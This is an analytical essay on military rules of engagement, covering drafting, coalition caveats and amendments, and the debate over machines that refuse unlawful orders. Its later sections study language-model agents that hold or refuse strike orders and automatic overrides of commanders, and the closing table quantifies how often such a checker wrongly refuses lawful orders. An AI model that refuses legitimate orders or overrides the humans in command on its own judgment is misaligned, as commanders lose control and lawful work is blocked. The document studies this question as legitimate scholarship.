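The Sanremo Handbook gives drafters a numbered list of rules to choose from. Each series covers one activity, and each letter within it is an option. Series 23, for instance, covers warning shots. Rule 23 A prohibits them, 23 D permits them, and the options between permit them only near certain things or to enforce certain instructions. Many rules contain the word "SPECIFY" where the drafter must insert a distance, a weapon or a nationality. Drafters can use spare letters to add rules that are not on the list.

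The drafter starts with the mission and its tasks, then chooses the compulsory rules. Every set of ROE must include a rule on each of the following, even if that rule is a prohibition: individual self-defence, unit self-defence, the protection of others, warnings and the carrying of weapons. Missions that go beyond self-defence also need a rule on using force to accomplish the mission. In armed conflict, the set also needs rules on attacking military objectives and dealing with neutrals. The drafter then looks through lists of rules for the environment and the type of task, checks the finished set against what the force has to do, and sends it for approval. A commander may retain a rule, so subordinates cannot use it until that commander releases it.

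Three kinds of message carry the rules. A commander asks for a rule with a ROE request (ROEREQ), and a higher headquarters grants or denies it with a ROE authorisation (ROEAUTH). The commander then passes the result to the force with a ROE implementation (ROEIMP), which can add guidance or hold back some of what the higher headquarters granted. Every message lists all the rules in force, so a unit needs only the latest one.

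Cole and colleagues work through an example at sea. A multinational force is enforcing United Nations sanctions against a country called Alpha. Warships from neighbouring Bravo are harassing the force, and smugglers are operating in Bravo's territorial waters. The on-scene commander requests two rules. Rule 20 D would permit force, up to deadly force, against anyone using force to interfere with the mission. Rule 50 F would permit entry into Bravo's waters to disrupt the smuggling. The menu leaves 50 F blank, so the commander has written that rule for this mission.

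The multinational commander authorises 20 D and refuses 50 F "at this time", because the UN secretary-general is pursuing a diplomatic solution. The commander on the scene then sends the ships an implementation message with 20 D added to the list and a note that they may not enter Bravo's waters.

The refusal was made for a diplomatic reason and leaves open whether entering would be lawful. The multinational commander could reverse it when the talks end. A planning system that recorded only "entry into Bravo's waters: prohibited" would lose the reason, and nobody reading the record later could tell whether the prohibition came from law or policy.

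### What happens when no rule applies

When the ROE do not mention a measure, the American default is permissive and the Sanremo default is restrictive. Neither applies without exceptions.

The document that sets out the American standing ROE also contains standing rules for the use of force, which cover support to civil authorities and land defence inside the United States, as well as law enforcement and security on military bases. These rules reverse the ROE's default, so any weapon or tactic they do not approve needs the secretary's permission. An American guard robot moved from a patrol abroad to the gate of a base would therefore need its default changed as well as its rules.

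The Sanremo method also allows some actions without a rule authorising them. Forces may use direct fire, and indirect fire that an observer can see land, unless a rule restricts them. Unobserved indirect fire needs a rule that authorises it. Ships may exercise ordinary navigation rights, such as innocent passage through another state's territorial sea, without specific authorisation.

Suppose the colonel's staff ask a language-model agent to arrange jamming of the launcher crew's radios, and the mission's ROE do not mention jamming. In the American system, the agent could go ahead if it established that the jamming was lawful, that it did not need a higher commander's approval and that no supplemental measure restricted it. This permissive default depends heavily on the agent's legal judgment and on its having a complete list of the restrictions. Under the Sanremo method, the agent would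 look for an authorised rule on electronic warfare, find none, and hold while the commander requested one. Holding is the right response because the agent has found no legal bar, and somebody could supply the missing authorisation.

If a message fails to arrive, a permissive system may do something the commander has forbidden, whereas a restrictive system will do nothing, perhaps while troops are waiting for it to act. An autonomous weapon out of radio contact cannot request guidance, so holding has the same effect as refusing.

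Some recent designs tend to be restrictive. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that certain engagements proceed only if every designated officer's separate software check allows them. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists rules for a language-model system guarding a checkpoint. Under one rule, the system falls back on defensive monitoring when a person's intent is ambiguous. This is sensible when the facts are uncertain, but it doesn't help when the facts are clear and the rules don't cover the situation, as with the jamming.

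For force beyond self-defence, a restrictive default seems safer in a machine that can't judge the law reliably. But a designer should be cautious about imposing one on a force whose own rules are permissive. The soldiers and the machine would then apply the same order differently, and the software would block options that the commander had deliberately left open.

### Coalitions and national caveats

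Each state in a coalition keeps control over its own troops. Cole and colleagues expect each nation's higher authority to approve the ROE for its forces, even when an international organisation authorises a common set. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council approves ROE by consensus of all member governments. Governments can still add national caveats, which are limits on their own forces within the coalition. In Afghanistan, some NATO governments limited where their troops could fight.

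A coalition headquarters can keep track of these differences in a matrix. Cole and colleagues give a sample for four unnamed nations stopping ships at sea:

| Action | Nation A | Nation B | Nation C | Nation D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend other nations' units | Yes | Yes | Yes | With higher permission |
| Fire warning shots | With higher permission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fire to disable a vessel | With higher permission | No | No | Yes |
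| Search and detain people | With higher permission | No | No | With higher permission |
| Board with the crew's cooperation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Board without cooperation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Board against opposition | No | No | No | If the threat of resistance is low |

Only Nation D's ships can board a suspected smuggler, but they are also the only ones that need permission to defend another nation's unit. A commander who sends them to do the boarding therefore can't count on them to protect the others. Software that assigned ships by position and speed alone would not account for these differences.

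Some caveats are policy, and the government concerned may be able to lift them quickly. Others come from a state's treaties or from its domestic law, which in some countries limits the use of deadly force to protect property or other people. A government may be able to lift these only by changing its law. A coalition commander can't waive either kind. If a matrix lists both kinds as "No", readers can't tell them apart. The matrix may also be incomplete, because Cole and colleagues ask governments to share their restrictions only as far as they can.

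American forces under multinational command follow the coalition's ROE for the mission if the secretary of defense has ordered it, but they always keep their own right of self-defence. If the coalition and US rules on self-defence seem to conflict, the troops refer the question up the American chain of command and follow the US rules until they have an answer.

### Where drafts go wrong

Drafters who work from menus and templates risk copying mistakes. Cole and colleagues warn that their models are only samples and must be tailored, but the samples themselves contain mistakes. In the sea example, the explanatory paragraph of the authorisation grants rule 20 C, although the commander had asked for 20 D and the list below it grants 20 D. The implementation message still has the authorisation's subject line. A person would probably notice the wrong rule number, because the message prints each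 rule in full and 20 C was already in force. Software that read only the rule numbers in the explanatory paragraph would get the wrong rule.

The American standing ROE have a similar problem. The main instruction, including the copy the Department of Defense released, assigns numbers 100 to 599 to the measures commanders can use to limit force. A later enclosure says that commanders below the combatant commander may use measures 200 to 699. Numbers 100 to 199 probably belong to combatant commanders, but that doesn't explain why one range ends at 599 and the other at 699. A staff officer can call a colleague to check, but a program that inferred the approving authority from the number might send a request to the wrong headquarters.

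Standard phrases can also stay in use after the circumstances that produced them have changed. In October 1983 a truck bomb killed 241 American marines and sailors at Beirut airport. Martins writes that the sentries had received contradictory ROE and responded tentatively as the truck approached. Afterwards, ground units widely added a reminder in capital letters at the top of their rules that soldiers may defend themselves. The model Sanremo cards still open with a statement that nothing in the ROE limits this right. But under the Sanremo menu a commander can choose rule 10 B, which permits only non-deadly force in individual self-defence, and American unit commanders can also limit individual self-defence. If a commander set such a limit and the staff reused the standard heading, that heading would be false.

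Martins argues that these errors all arise because armies treat ROE like legislation. Headquarters write a text, add to it whenever something new comes up and seldom remove anything. They expect soldiers to consult and interpret the result, and they leave lawyers to prosecute the soldiers who get it wrong. This can work for a taxpayer with an accountant and several weeks to spare, but an eighteen-year-old rifleman has neither the adviser nor the time, and the guidance reaches him through many layers of command.

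Martins shows how the wording of rules can diverge by comparing the basic self-defence rule in four American infantry units. One allowed force against a clear demonstration of hostile intent, another allowed it against a clearly imminent attack, and a third defined hostile acts to include threats of imminent attack. The fourth allowed a soldier who was fired upon to return fire, and did not mention hostile intent. Martins sees nothing inherently wrong with any of these versions, but the variety makes common training difficult. The problem would be worse for software, because a program applying the fourth version literally would wait for the enemy to shoot first.

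Spoken instructions can also depart from the card. American troops in Somalia in 1993 carried a card that allowed force against threats of attack, but one marine said in a sworn statement that he had been told not to fire at civilians unless they fired first. He was a witness in the case of Gunnery Sergeant Harry Conde, who had fired a grenade launcher loaded with buckshot at two Somali youths after one of them grabbed his sunglasses. A court-martial rejected Conde's claim of self-defence and convicted him of assault. Two days after the shooting, another marine under the same rules killed a boy who had ignored repeated warnings and reached into the back of the marine's truck with an object in his hand. The investigating officer found that the marine had acted appropriately, and the command dismissed the charges. Both outcomes seem right, but soldiers concluded from the prosecutions that any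 shot could lead to a trial. An Army colonel wrote that after one such case some soldiers had hesitated to shoot even when under fire.

Martins wanted a short set of standing rules that soldiers would practise in realistic scenarios, and a common format for adding mission-specific rules. American doctrine has since moved somewhat closer to this approach. The standing ROE now put the basic definitions in an unclassified section for training, and the US chapter recommends exercises in which actors approach a checkpoint and gradually become more threatening. The chapter still acknowledges that the Army has little specific doctrine on training soldiers in ROE.

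His argument applies only partly to machines, because much of it rests on how fear and stress affect memory, and software can store a thousand rules without forgetting any. Contradictory versions of the rules are still a problem for software. Well-trained soldiers can often tell what a badly worded rule was meant to achieve, and they can ask a sergeant when they can't. A program has to apply one of the versions it has received, and unless it was designed to check for conflicts and pause, it may do so without anyone noticing that the versions differed.

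## How rules of engagement change during an operation

If the colonel wants the strike, he should ask the task force commander to lift the ban on foreseeable civilian harm for this launcher. The ROE section of an American operation order includes procedures for such requests, according to Just Security's legal commentary *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*.

### What prompts a change

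ROE often change because an operation enters a new phase. In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an American submarine torpedoed the Iranian frigate Dena off Sri Lanka and killed at least 87 sailors. In WBUR's *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?*, the former Navy lawyer Mark Nevitt compares the move from peacetime to wartime ROE to a toggle switch. An American captain must generally see a hostile act or hostile intent before firing in peacetime, but may attack a positively identified enemy warship without warning in an armed conflict. Nevitt thought the attack was lawful but wanted to know more about what the Americans had done for the survivors. The Geneva Conventions require all possible measures to rescue the shipwrecked, and no change in ROE can remove that duty.

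New threats and civilian deaths also prompt changes, often in opposite directions. Johnson allowed strikes on North Vietnam's missile sites after a missile brought down an American aircraft, whereas McChrystal tightened the Afghan rules two months after the bombing of Gerani. Sometimes the main cause is a change of policy or of government.

The task force commander's superiors could also lift the ban. Whoever lifts it, each headquarters below must then adjust its own orders and brief its troops. Just Security quotes Martins as writing that the standing ROE "undergo amplification at as many as nine subordinate levels of authority", so a change at the top may require edits to the orders at all nine levels before it reaches a rifleman.

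### Tightening and loosening

A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper describes a commander's authorities as the "left and right limits" of freedom of action. Subordinates may move those limits inwards but not outwards. Just Security compares the result to a Russian nesting doll, because each commander's rules must fit inside those of the commander above. For force beyond self-defence, the test looks like this:

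permitted = allowed by law AND by the secretary of defense AND by every commander down to the unit

Any level in the chain of command can stop an action by adding a restriction, but lifting a restriction may not be enough to allow the action, because another level may have imposed the same limit. Suppose a division headquarters sits between the colonel and the task force, and has copied the ban on civilian harm into its own orders. The task force commander can lift the original ban, but the drone is still not allowed to fire until the division lifts its own.

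The division commander can also relax some rules without asking permission. If the division had banned night strikes on its own initiative, its commander could lift the ban at any time, because the division would still be within the task force's rules.

American commanders' power to tighten the rules is limited too, since they cannot restrict unit self-defence. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for US military lawyers, also says they must tell the secretary about restrictions they add. This makes sense because restrictions can defeat a policy as thoroughly as disobedience can. If the secretary authorises strikes on launchers to keep the road open and three commanders each add a small safety margin, nobody may be able to strike a launcher in time. Petraeus found extra limits of this kind in Afghanistan in 2010. However, the duty covers only rules the secretary approved,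 so it would not reveal a battalion's additions to a rule that the task force commander wrote.

Some changes to the ROE concern only who may approve a strike. In December 2016, one such change let the American general leading the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq delegate approval of certain strikes to lower levels. His spokesman, quoted by The Cipher Brief, called the change procedural. He said the same standards still applied, and a coalition officer and an Iraqi officer still had to approve every strike. By that account, the change permitted no new kind of strike, but it could still have affected which strikes went ahead, since a lower headquarters may have fewer analysts and less time.

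### How amendments fail

The simplest failure is delay. The launcher will leave before dawn, so if the colonel asks for an amendment at 2 a.m. and gets it at 6 a.m., it will be useless even though everyone followed the procedure.

Suppose instead that the task force commander agrees at three. The drone's crew receives the message, but an artillery battery on the same road does not. Until somebody notices, the two units will follow different rules, each believing its own are current. Even with the Sanremo format, a unit that missed the latest message can't tell from the previous one that the rules have changed. Nor can a drone that has lost its radio link. Frequent changes make such mismatches more likely. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* reports that troops often complain about rules that change frequently or that nobody explains properly.

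If the task force commander lifts a ban over the radio and nobody writes it down, the next shift will apply the ban again. A language-model agent that relies on the written record would hold the strike order despite the commander's permission. If the agent accepted the staff's word instead, anyone could get a strike approved by claiming that the commander had allowed it.

Officers also change ROE orally without the authority to do so. Hegseth writes in his book *The War on Warriors* that, as a junior Army officer in Iraq, he told his soldiers to ignore legal advice about ROE he disagreed with. Just Security's *Hypothetical Legal Advice to SecDef Hegseth on “No Quarter” Statement* (2026), an imaginary memorandum from the Pentagon's general counsel, cites the passage. A headquarters that checked only the written rules would not have found this instruction.

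Temporary permissions can outlast their purpose. *Purpose And Scope*, part of a Navy manual, describes the policies in the American standing ROE as "in effect until rescinded". That is sensible for permanent rules, but if the task force commander's exception for launchers also has no end date, a new drone crew could find it a month later and use it when the road is no longer under threat. Software would keep applying it indefinitely. An expiry time would prevent this, but the permission could then run out in the middle of an attack.

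### The 2017 change in Afghanistan

For some years before 2017, American aircraft in Afghanistan could generally strike the Taliban only near American troops or Afghan units with American advisers. Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense, told Congress on 3 October 2017 that he had removed this requirement. "It used to be we have to basically be in contact with that enemy," he said, according to Military Times' *Mattis reveals new rules of engagement* (2017). After the change, the American commander in Afghanistan could order attacks on Taliban training camps or assembly areas with no friendly troops nearby.

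Mattis said the old restriction had kept the military from fully using its air power. Trump had promised that August to lift restrictions, and the White House had let Mattis revise the rules as he saw fit.

At the same time, Mattis sent American advisers, most of whom had worked only at the highest headquarters, to lower-level units closer to the fighting. Afghan units needed these advisers to call in American aircraft, so the move would have led to more airstrikes even under the old rule.

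The law had never required targets to be near friendly troops. Just Security's *The Newly Relaxed Rules of Engagement in Afghanistan and Civilian Casualties*, which defends dropping the proximity requirement, explains that an attacker must reasonably identify the target, wherever friendly troops are. It argues that the requirement gave the Taliban an undeserved "windfall of protection", and that fighters who were safe in their camps could go on to harm civilians elsewhere. It adds that pilots helping troops under fire are in a hurry, which may make mistakes more likely. But it concedes that the requirement had protected civilians, and expects commanders to put more effort into other precautions without it.

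### What the casualty figures show

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, counted 631 civilians killed or injured in air operations in 2017. The 2016 figure is calculated from UNAMA's statement that the 2017 total was 7 percent higher. Kate Clark's *Record Numbers of Civilian Casualties Overall, from Suicide Attacks and Air Strikes* gives UNAMA's figures for 2018 and the number of weapons American aircraft released. The 2019 figures come from UNAMA's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*.

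| Year | Civilian casualties from air operations | Of whom killed | Weapons released by US aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 590 | Not available here | 1,337 |
| 2017 | 631 | 295 | About 4,360 |
| 2018 | 1,015 | 536 | 7,362 |
| 2019 | 1,045 | 700 | 7,423 |

Casualties rose by 61 percent in the first full year after the change, and deaths more than doubled in two years. UNAMA linked the increase in American strikes to both the relaxed rules and the extra forces that arrived in Afghanistan at the end of 2017. In 2019 the total rose for the fifth year in a row, so the trend had begun well before Mattis changed the rules.

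An American military spokesman defended the 2017 record by saying that civilian casualties had risen far less than the number of weapons dropped (Army Times, *UN report Afghan JTACs needed to curb civilian deaths*, 2018). The figures in the table support his claim, but most of 2017 had passed before Mattis announced the change.

Casualties per American weapon appear to have risen after 2017. The casualty totals include strikes by the Afghan Air Force, but the weapons figures cover only American aircraft, so this comparison uses only casualties caused by international forces, whose airstrikes were largely American. Those airstrikes caused 632 casualties in 2018, more than twice as many as in 2017, and about 750 in 2019. There were roughly nine casualties per hundred American weapons in 2018 and ten in 2019, compared with at most seven in 2017. More strikes probably do not explain the whole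 increase in casualties. The new rules could have contributed, but so could different targets or more fighting near homes.

Some of the worst strikes would probably have been allowed under the old rule. In July 2018, an airstrike in Kunduz province killed 14 women and children from one family while Afghan troops and their international partners were fighting nearby. In March 2019, a strike in Kunduz city, reportedly to defend forces on the ground, killed 13 civilians, ten of them children.

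An attack in September 2019 is harder to classify. American drones struck a wooded area in Nangarhar province where about 150 labourers had come to harvest pine nuts. UNAMA verified at least 20 civilian deaths. The labourers had told the Afghan authorities in writing that they would be there, and many were asleep in tents when the drones struck. There was no battle around them. But the Americans were aiming at Islamic State, and the requirement that Mattis removed concerned the Taliban, so keeping it might not have prevented this attack either.

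The loosening probably contributed to the rise in casualties, since its purpose was to allow more strikes, but how much it contributed can't be determined from the figures. Nor can the lawfulness of particular strikes, which depends on what the attackers knew and expected. In 2019, UNAMA said international forces' targeting protocols permitted attacks on some people and objects that were not legitimate targets under the law of armed conflict. If that was correct, the protocols allowed unlawful attacks, whereas removing the proximity requirement only lifted a restriction that the law did not impose.

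### The easing of strike approvals in 2025

In February 2025, Hegseth met U.S. Africa Command leaders in Germany and signed a directive that relaxed the limits on airstrikes and special operations raids outside conventional battlefields. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* cited unnamed officials for this account, and Hegseth confirmed it on social media, writing "Correct". The Pentagon did not publish the directive.

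According to those officials, commanders needed fewer approvals from above and could target a wider range of people. Under Biden, strikes had typically focused on the leaders of terrorist groups. Dan Lamothe of the Washington Post also reported that commanders could act without high-level approvals the previous administration had required. CBS did not know whether commands outside Africa had received the same directive, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* could not establish when the policy took effect.

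The argument for the change was mostly about speed. According to an official cited in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), military leaders blamed the White House's heavy involvement under Biden for slow responses to targets that might soon disappear. A National Security Council spokesman complained of "Biden-era bureaucracy" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025).

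Earlier approval systems were elaborate. CBS describes a leaked study of drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, when seven decision-makers, including the president, had to approve a strike and any one of them could stop it. A system like that will lose some targets, but each approval gives somebody a chance to notice a mistake.

Supporters could point to the American campaign against the Houthis in Yemen that spring. General Alex Grynkewich, then director of operations for the Joint Staff, said that delegating authority to the operational commander had allowed a faster tempo against a much broader set of targets, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US when it comes to war* (2026). His remarks show that the delegation had practical effects, but not whether the additional targets were well chosen. A senior defence official had told CBS that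 the new approach could weaken terrorist groups faster but also raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

Just Security's *The Pragmatic Reasons For Strict Rules of Engagement* suggests a compromise in which commanders would keep strict rules for the whole theatre, but a higher headquarters could set separate rules for particular targets after assessing proportionality itself. This would work in the launcher case if the headquarters could answer before dawn.

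### "No stupid rules of engagement"

On 30 September 2025, Hegseth told hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that American forces "don't fight with stupid rules of engagement". He promised "common sense, maximum lethality and authority for warfighters". He did not name any rule he was cancelling in the speech.

He used the phrase again on 2 March 2026, at a briefing on the war with Iran, and said American forces had "maximum authorities". Two days later he described "our rules of engagement" as "bold, precise, and designed to unleash American power". So this war had ROE. Daniel Maurer, a retired Army lawyer who spoke on the WBUR programme, thought it absurd to suggest it had none.

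The text of those rules is classified. The Joint Staff's list of directives still included the 2005 standing ROE in January 2026, and Military.com described them as the backbone of American practice that March. Even so, the rules for Iran could be much looser, because supplemental measures can grant wide authority without changing the standing document.

A language-model agent needs to distinguish a speech from an order, because it may be given both. Suppose a staff officer gives an agent the ROE annex and a transcript of the 2 March briefing, then asks it to draft a strike order. The secretary outranks every officer who worked on the annex, but his remarks to reporters did not amend it, because ROE change only when someone with authority issues an order.

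There is a reasonable case for looser rules in a war like this one. Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) observes that restrictive rules designed for peacetime have spread into wartime operations. Maurer explains that counterinsurgency calls for tight rules because the aim is to win over the population, while a war against tanks, ships and aircraft, ideally fought away from civilians, calls for looser ones. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Washington Examiner that it was good "to constrain the warfighter as little as possible".

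Critics doubt that Hegseth was making this argument. Ackerman (2025), in *Hegseth Unbound the Troops and Ran Into the Law*, accuses him of conflating ROE with the law of war and ignoring both. Maurer worried that disrespect for the rules among senior leaders could spread down the ranks, although he thought American forces were too well trained for many pilots or captains to act on it.

Human Rights Watch (2026) criticised the Pentagon's actions as well as its secretary's statements. Hegseth had replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams whose job was to limit harm to civilians. The criticism is serious because the defence of the 2017 loosening relied on other precautions to make up for the rule Mattis had removed, and by 2026 the Pentagon was cutting back some of those precautions as well as loosening rules.

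The bombing of a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war made the dispute more urgent. Local media reported more than 150 deaths. A week later, according to Reuters, American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible but had not reached a final conclusion. Ben Rhodes, a former adviser to Obama, blamed looser ROE, but the evidence available then did not establish that they were the cause. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school as part of an Iranian naval base, so the attackers may have relied on old information. Strict rules do not prevent a strike if everyone involved believes the building is military, though an additional review might have caught the error.

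On 13 March, Hegseth promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". Giving no quarter means killing enemies who try to surrender instead of taking them prisoner. The law of armed conflict prohibits this, as well as declaring or threatening it. The imaginary memorandum in Just Security argues that the remark probably broke the law, whatever Hegseth meant by it, and advises him to retract it. Others might call it a figure of speech, and the memorandum does not claim that any commander passed it on as an order. If one had, American troops would have had to refuse it, because no change to the ROE could make it lawful.

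## Refusing only what the law forbids

A system that refuses only what the law of armed conflict forbids would carry out the colonel's strike on the launcher, because only the mission's ROE ban it. The watchman would probably die, and the task force commander could only discipline the colonel afterwards.

### The case for a legal limit

The law changes less often than policy. Between 2013 and 2025, American presidents changed the standards for drone strikes several times, while the treaty rule on proportionality stayed the same. A drone that lost its radio link during one of those changes could have kept applying an outdated policy, but its proportionality rule would still have been correct.

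A system that refuses only what the law forbids never has to work out whether somebody had the authority to lift a limit, because no commander can waive the law. If the colonel tells a language-model agent that the task force commander has radioed approval for the strike, the agent can ignore the claim, because the approval doesn't affect whether the strike is lawful.

A legal limit also interferes least with command. Commanders may need to change their ROE overnight, and a machine that refuses only unlawful orders leaves them free to do so. Armies already expect roughly the same of soldiers, who must refuse manifestly unlawful orders and otherwise obey.

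The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a moral argument for law-abiding machines in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He cited a US Army survey of soldiers back from Iraq, some of whom held permissive attitudes to abuse and torture. A robot would not act out of anger or fear, so it might follow the law more consistently than soldiers do. Arkin thought the work would be justified if robots did better than soldiers, even if they still made mistakes. His argument supports building machines that follow the law, but it doesn't show that they should ignore every other limit.

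### Whose law the machine would enforce

Additional Protocol I requires attackers who can choose between targets offering a similar military advantage to pick the one where a strike would endanger civilians least. The United States, which never ratified the treaty, does not accept that this rule binds it as customary law. Suppose a second launcher stood in an open field, and destroying either would help the supply road equally. A British system would have to refuse the strike beside the warehouse, while an American system might allow it.

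States also disagree about which orders a subordinate should refuse. Grimal and Pollard compare the practice of nine states in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. American, British and Philippine doctrine mainly tells soldiers to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones. Canada describes a manifestly unlawful order as one that would shock the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person. Germany goes furthest. Its soldiers should not carry out an order that violates human dignity, serves no military use, or demands more than anyone could reasonably expect of them.

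Courts treated two officers who objected to the Iraq war very differently. Ehren Watada, an American lieutenant, refused to deploy in 2006 because he believed the war was unlawful. The court would not hear that defence, and he left the Army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A German major had refused to work on a NATO software project that might have supported the same war. Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted him in 2005, relying on his constitutional right to freedom of conscience.

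Both cases concern the decision to go to war, which a targeting system would not normally review, but they show that a designer can't copy a soldier's right to refuse directly into software. Grimal and Pollard list three reasons people refuse orders: to prevent a wrong, to follow their conscience and to avoid harm to themselves. They argue that only the first applies to a machine. The German court was protecting the major as well as the people the project might have harmed, and software doesn't need the protection the court gave him.

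### Grimal and Pollard's test

Grimal and Pollard, legal scholars at the University of Buckingham, want machines to refuse orders. They argue that the legal duty to take precautions will require a commander to use a machine if it can check an attack better than the staff can and using it is feasible. They add that a machine has none of the strong reasons soldiers have to stay quiet about a bad order, such as the risk of a court-martial or of looking like a coward to their friends.

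Their proposed system puts each order through four stages:

1. It authenticates the order.
2. It checks distinction, proportionality and precautions, and repeats the checks as circumstances change.
3. It compares the order with the rest of the law and with national doctrine, including ROE. It also looks for signs that the person giving the order is acting out of revenge or fear.
4. It either refuses or lets the order go ahead, if necessary while continuing to check it.

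The system can refuse an order in several ways. In a "passive" refusal, it tells the person what is wrong and allows a similar order. In an "active" refusal, it rejects the order immediately but still allows similar ones. In a "preventative" refusal, it also blocks similar orders in future. None of these sends the order to a higher authority for approval, so the design has no exact equivalent of a hold.

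The launcher strike would pass the second stage if the machine's assessment matched the legal adviser's. It would fail the third, because the mission's ROE ban it. So Grimal and Pollard would have a machine enforce both the law and the ROE, and they reject a check limited to manifestly unlawful orders as too narrow.

Their diagram of the test misstates the proportionality check. In the diagram, the machine must determine whether "the value of the target" is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and refuse if it is not. The law compares the expected civilian harm with the advantage, and prohibits the attack if the harm is excessive. This is surely a drafting slip, and a lawyer would correct it without thinking, but a programmer who followed the diagram literally would build a machine that refused attacks because they were proportionate.

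Grimal and Pollard compare their system to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which automatically lowers the nose when the pilot has raised it too far. Their footnote includes a counterexample, the malfunctioning anti-stall system that led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. An automatic override is an improvement only if it is right more often than the person it overrides when the two disagree.

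### What the law leaves to choice

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear view of a half-dressed enemy soldier running along the top of a trench. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy soldiers, but it didn't require him to shoot.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base an argument against autonomous weapons on this permission. They assume, for the sake of argument, that machines could follow the law at least as well as people. But they argue that a weapon that attacks whenever the law allows would remove the possibility that somebody decides not to. Militaries could move from using lawful force selectively towards using it against every lawful target. The launcher's sleeping crew are lawful targets of the kind that soldiers have sometimes spared.

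Shany and Shereshevsky want a person to be able to intervene in the targeting decision while an attack is under way. They do not propose a machine that refuses orders. In terms of the three layers, the machine might apply the law, but a person would decide whether to use the force the law permits.

Human choice also produces massacres, since soldiers who are free to show mercy are also free to act on anger. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that their argument depends on choice itself rather than on compassion, and that even a whim leaves the enemy some hope of a different outcome. The point about whims is harder to accept, because a prisoner shot by a furious guard has gained nothing from the guard's freedom to choose. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that autonomous weapons might be justified if they reduced suffering dramatically. They also accept that a weapon designed to hold back in some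 lawful cases would weaken their argument, although the weapon would be holding back because somebody had programmed it to.

Their objection is strongest against an autonomous weapon that treats a target's lawfulness as sufficient reason to fire. It is weaker against a system that only checks orders. If the colonel must still choose the launcher and order the strike, the colonel can still leave the crew alone. But targeting software that marks a strike "lawful" could push staff toward attacking, because a busy officer may read the mark as a recommendation. A narrower message, such as "no legal bar found", would be more accurate.

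### Why following the law is hard for a machine

Schieman (2022), who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in *LAWS and the Law* that people underestimate how hard it is to follow law because they do it so easily themselves. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Schieman identifies difficulties with the kinds of rules involved, their wording and how they combine.

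Laws of war vary in how specific they are. A ban on a named weapon is close to a computer instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right", which anyone who understands it knows how to apply. Proportionality is much closer to a moral rule such as "treat people with respect", which covers countless situations but leaves people to work out what respect requires in each. Other laws of war fall at many points between the two.

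The wording is also often vague. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. How strict this rule is depends on what counts as "reasonable". People learn how to use such words from their own communities, which use them differently.

Rules also depend on other rules for their meaning. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibit killing enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare interpreted this as a ban on assassination and on putting a price on an enemy's head. A machine given only the 1907 sentence would be unlikely to reach that interpretation.

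Schieman's other example is ambulances. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. In counterinsurgency wars, ROE have often allowed soldiers to attack unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving medical care, because insurgents also used such vehicles to recover weapons. The case is even harder than he suggests, because wounded fighters who can no longer fight are protected even without the emblem, which makes protected people easier to recognise. Soldiers who knew that a van held only such men could not lawfully attack it, whatever the ROE allowed.

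Schieman considers the important objection that a machine may not need to understand the law at all, because engineers could train it on many examples of lawful attacks until its behaviour complied. He has some sympathy with this but doubts that the machine would learn the right rule. The law forbids intentionally targeting civilians, but the machine might learn a similar rule that fails in unfamiliar cases. Its developers might not be able to tell the difference by inspecting it.

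He was writing when ChatGPT was new. Language models have since become much better at interpreting ordinary language, so vague wording is probably less of an obstacle now. Today's models can also state the rule about civilians, which the machine in his example could not. But a model that can state a rule doesn't necessarily follow it, so this part of his objection still applies.

Proportionality remains the hardest rule to automate. In the launcher case, the legal adviser weighed a watchman's life against attacks on a supply road. Grimal and Pollard maintain that a machine would need values for people and objects to assess proportionality, and that programmers can ultimately assign them. An identifiable commander is responsible for a civilian casualty threshold. If an engineer instead decided that one civilian life was worth a certain number of convoys, the machine would apply that figure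 as if it were law, although no treaty contains it.

### How many refusals would be right

Even an accurate legal checker would mostly refuse lawful orders if unlawful ones were rare. Suppose a force issues 10,000 orders, of which 50 are unlawful, and the checker is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. These are invented numbers, and they give the following averages:

| | Refused | Carried out | Total |
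|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Lawful orders | 497.5 | 9,452.5 | 9,950 |
| All orders | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

The checker stops nearly all the unlawful orders. But only 47.5 of its 545 refusals, or about 9 percent, are correct, and the rest block lawful orders.

Even at 99 percent accuracy, the checker would make about 149 refusals, of which only a third would be correct. For half its refusals to be correct while it still caught 95 percent of the unlawful orders, it could wrongly refuse only about one in 210 lawful orders.

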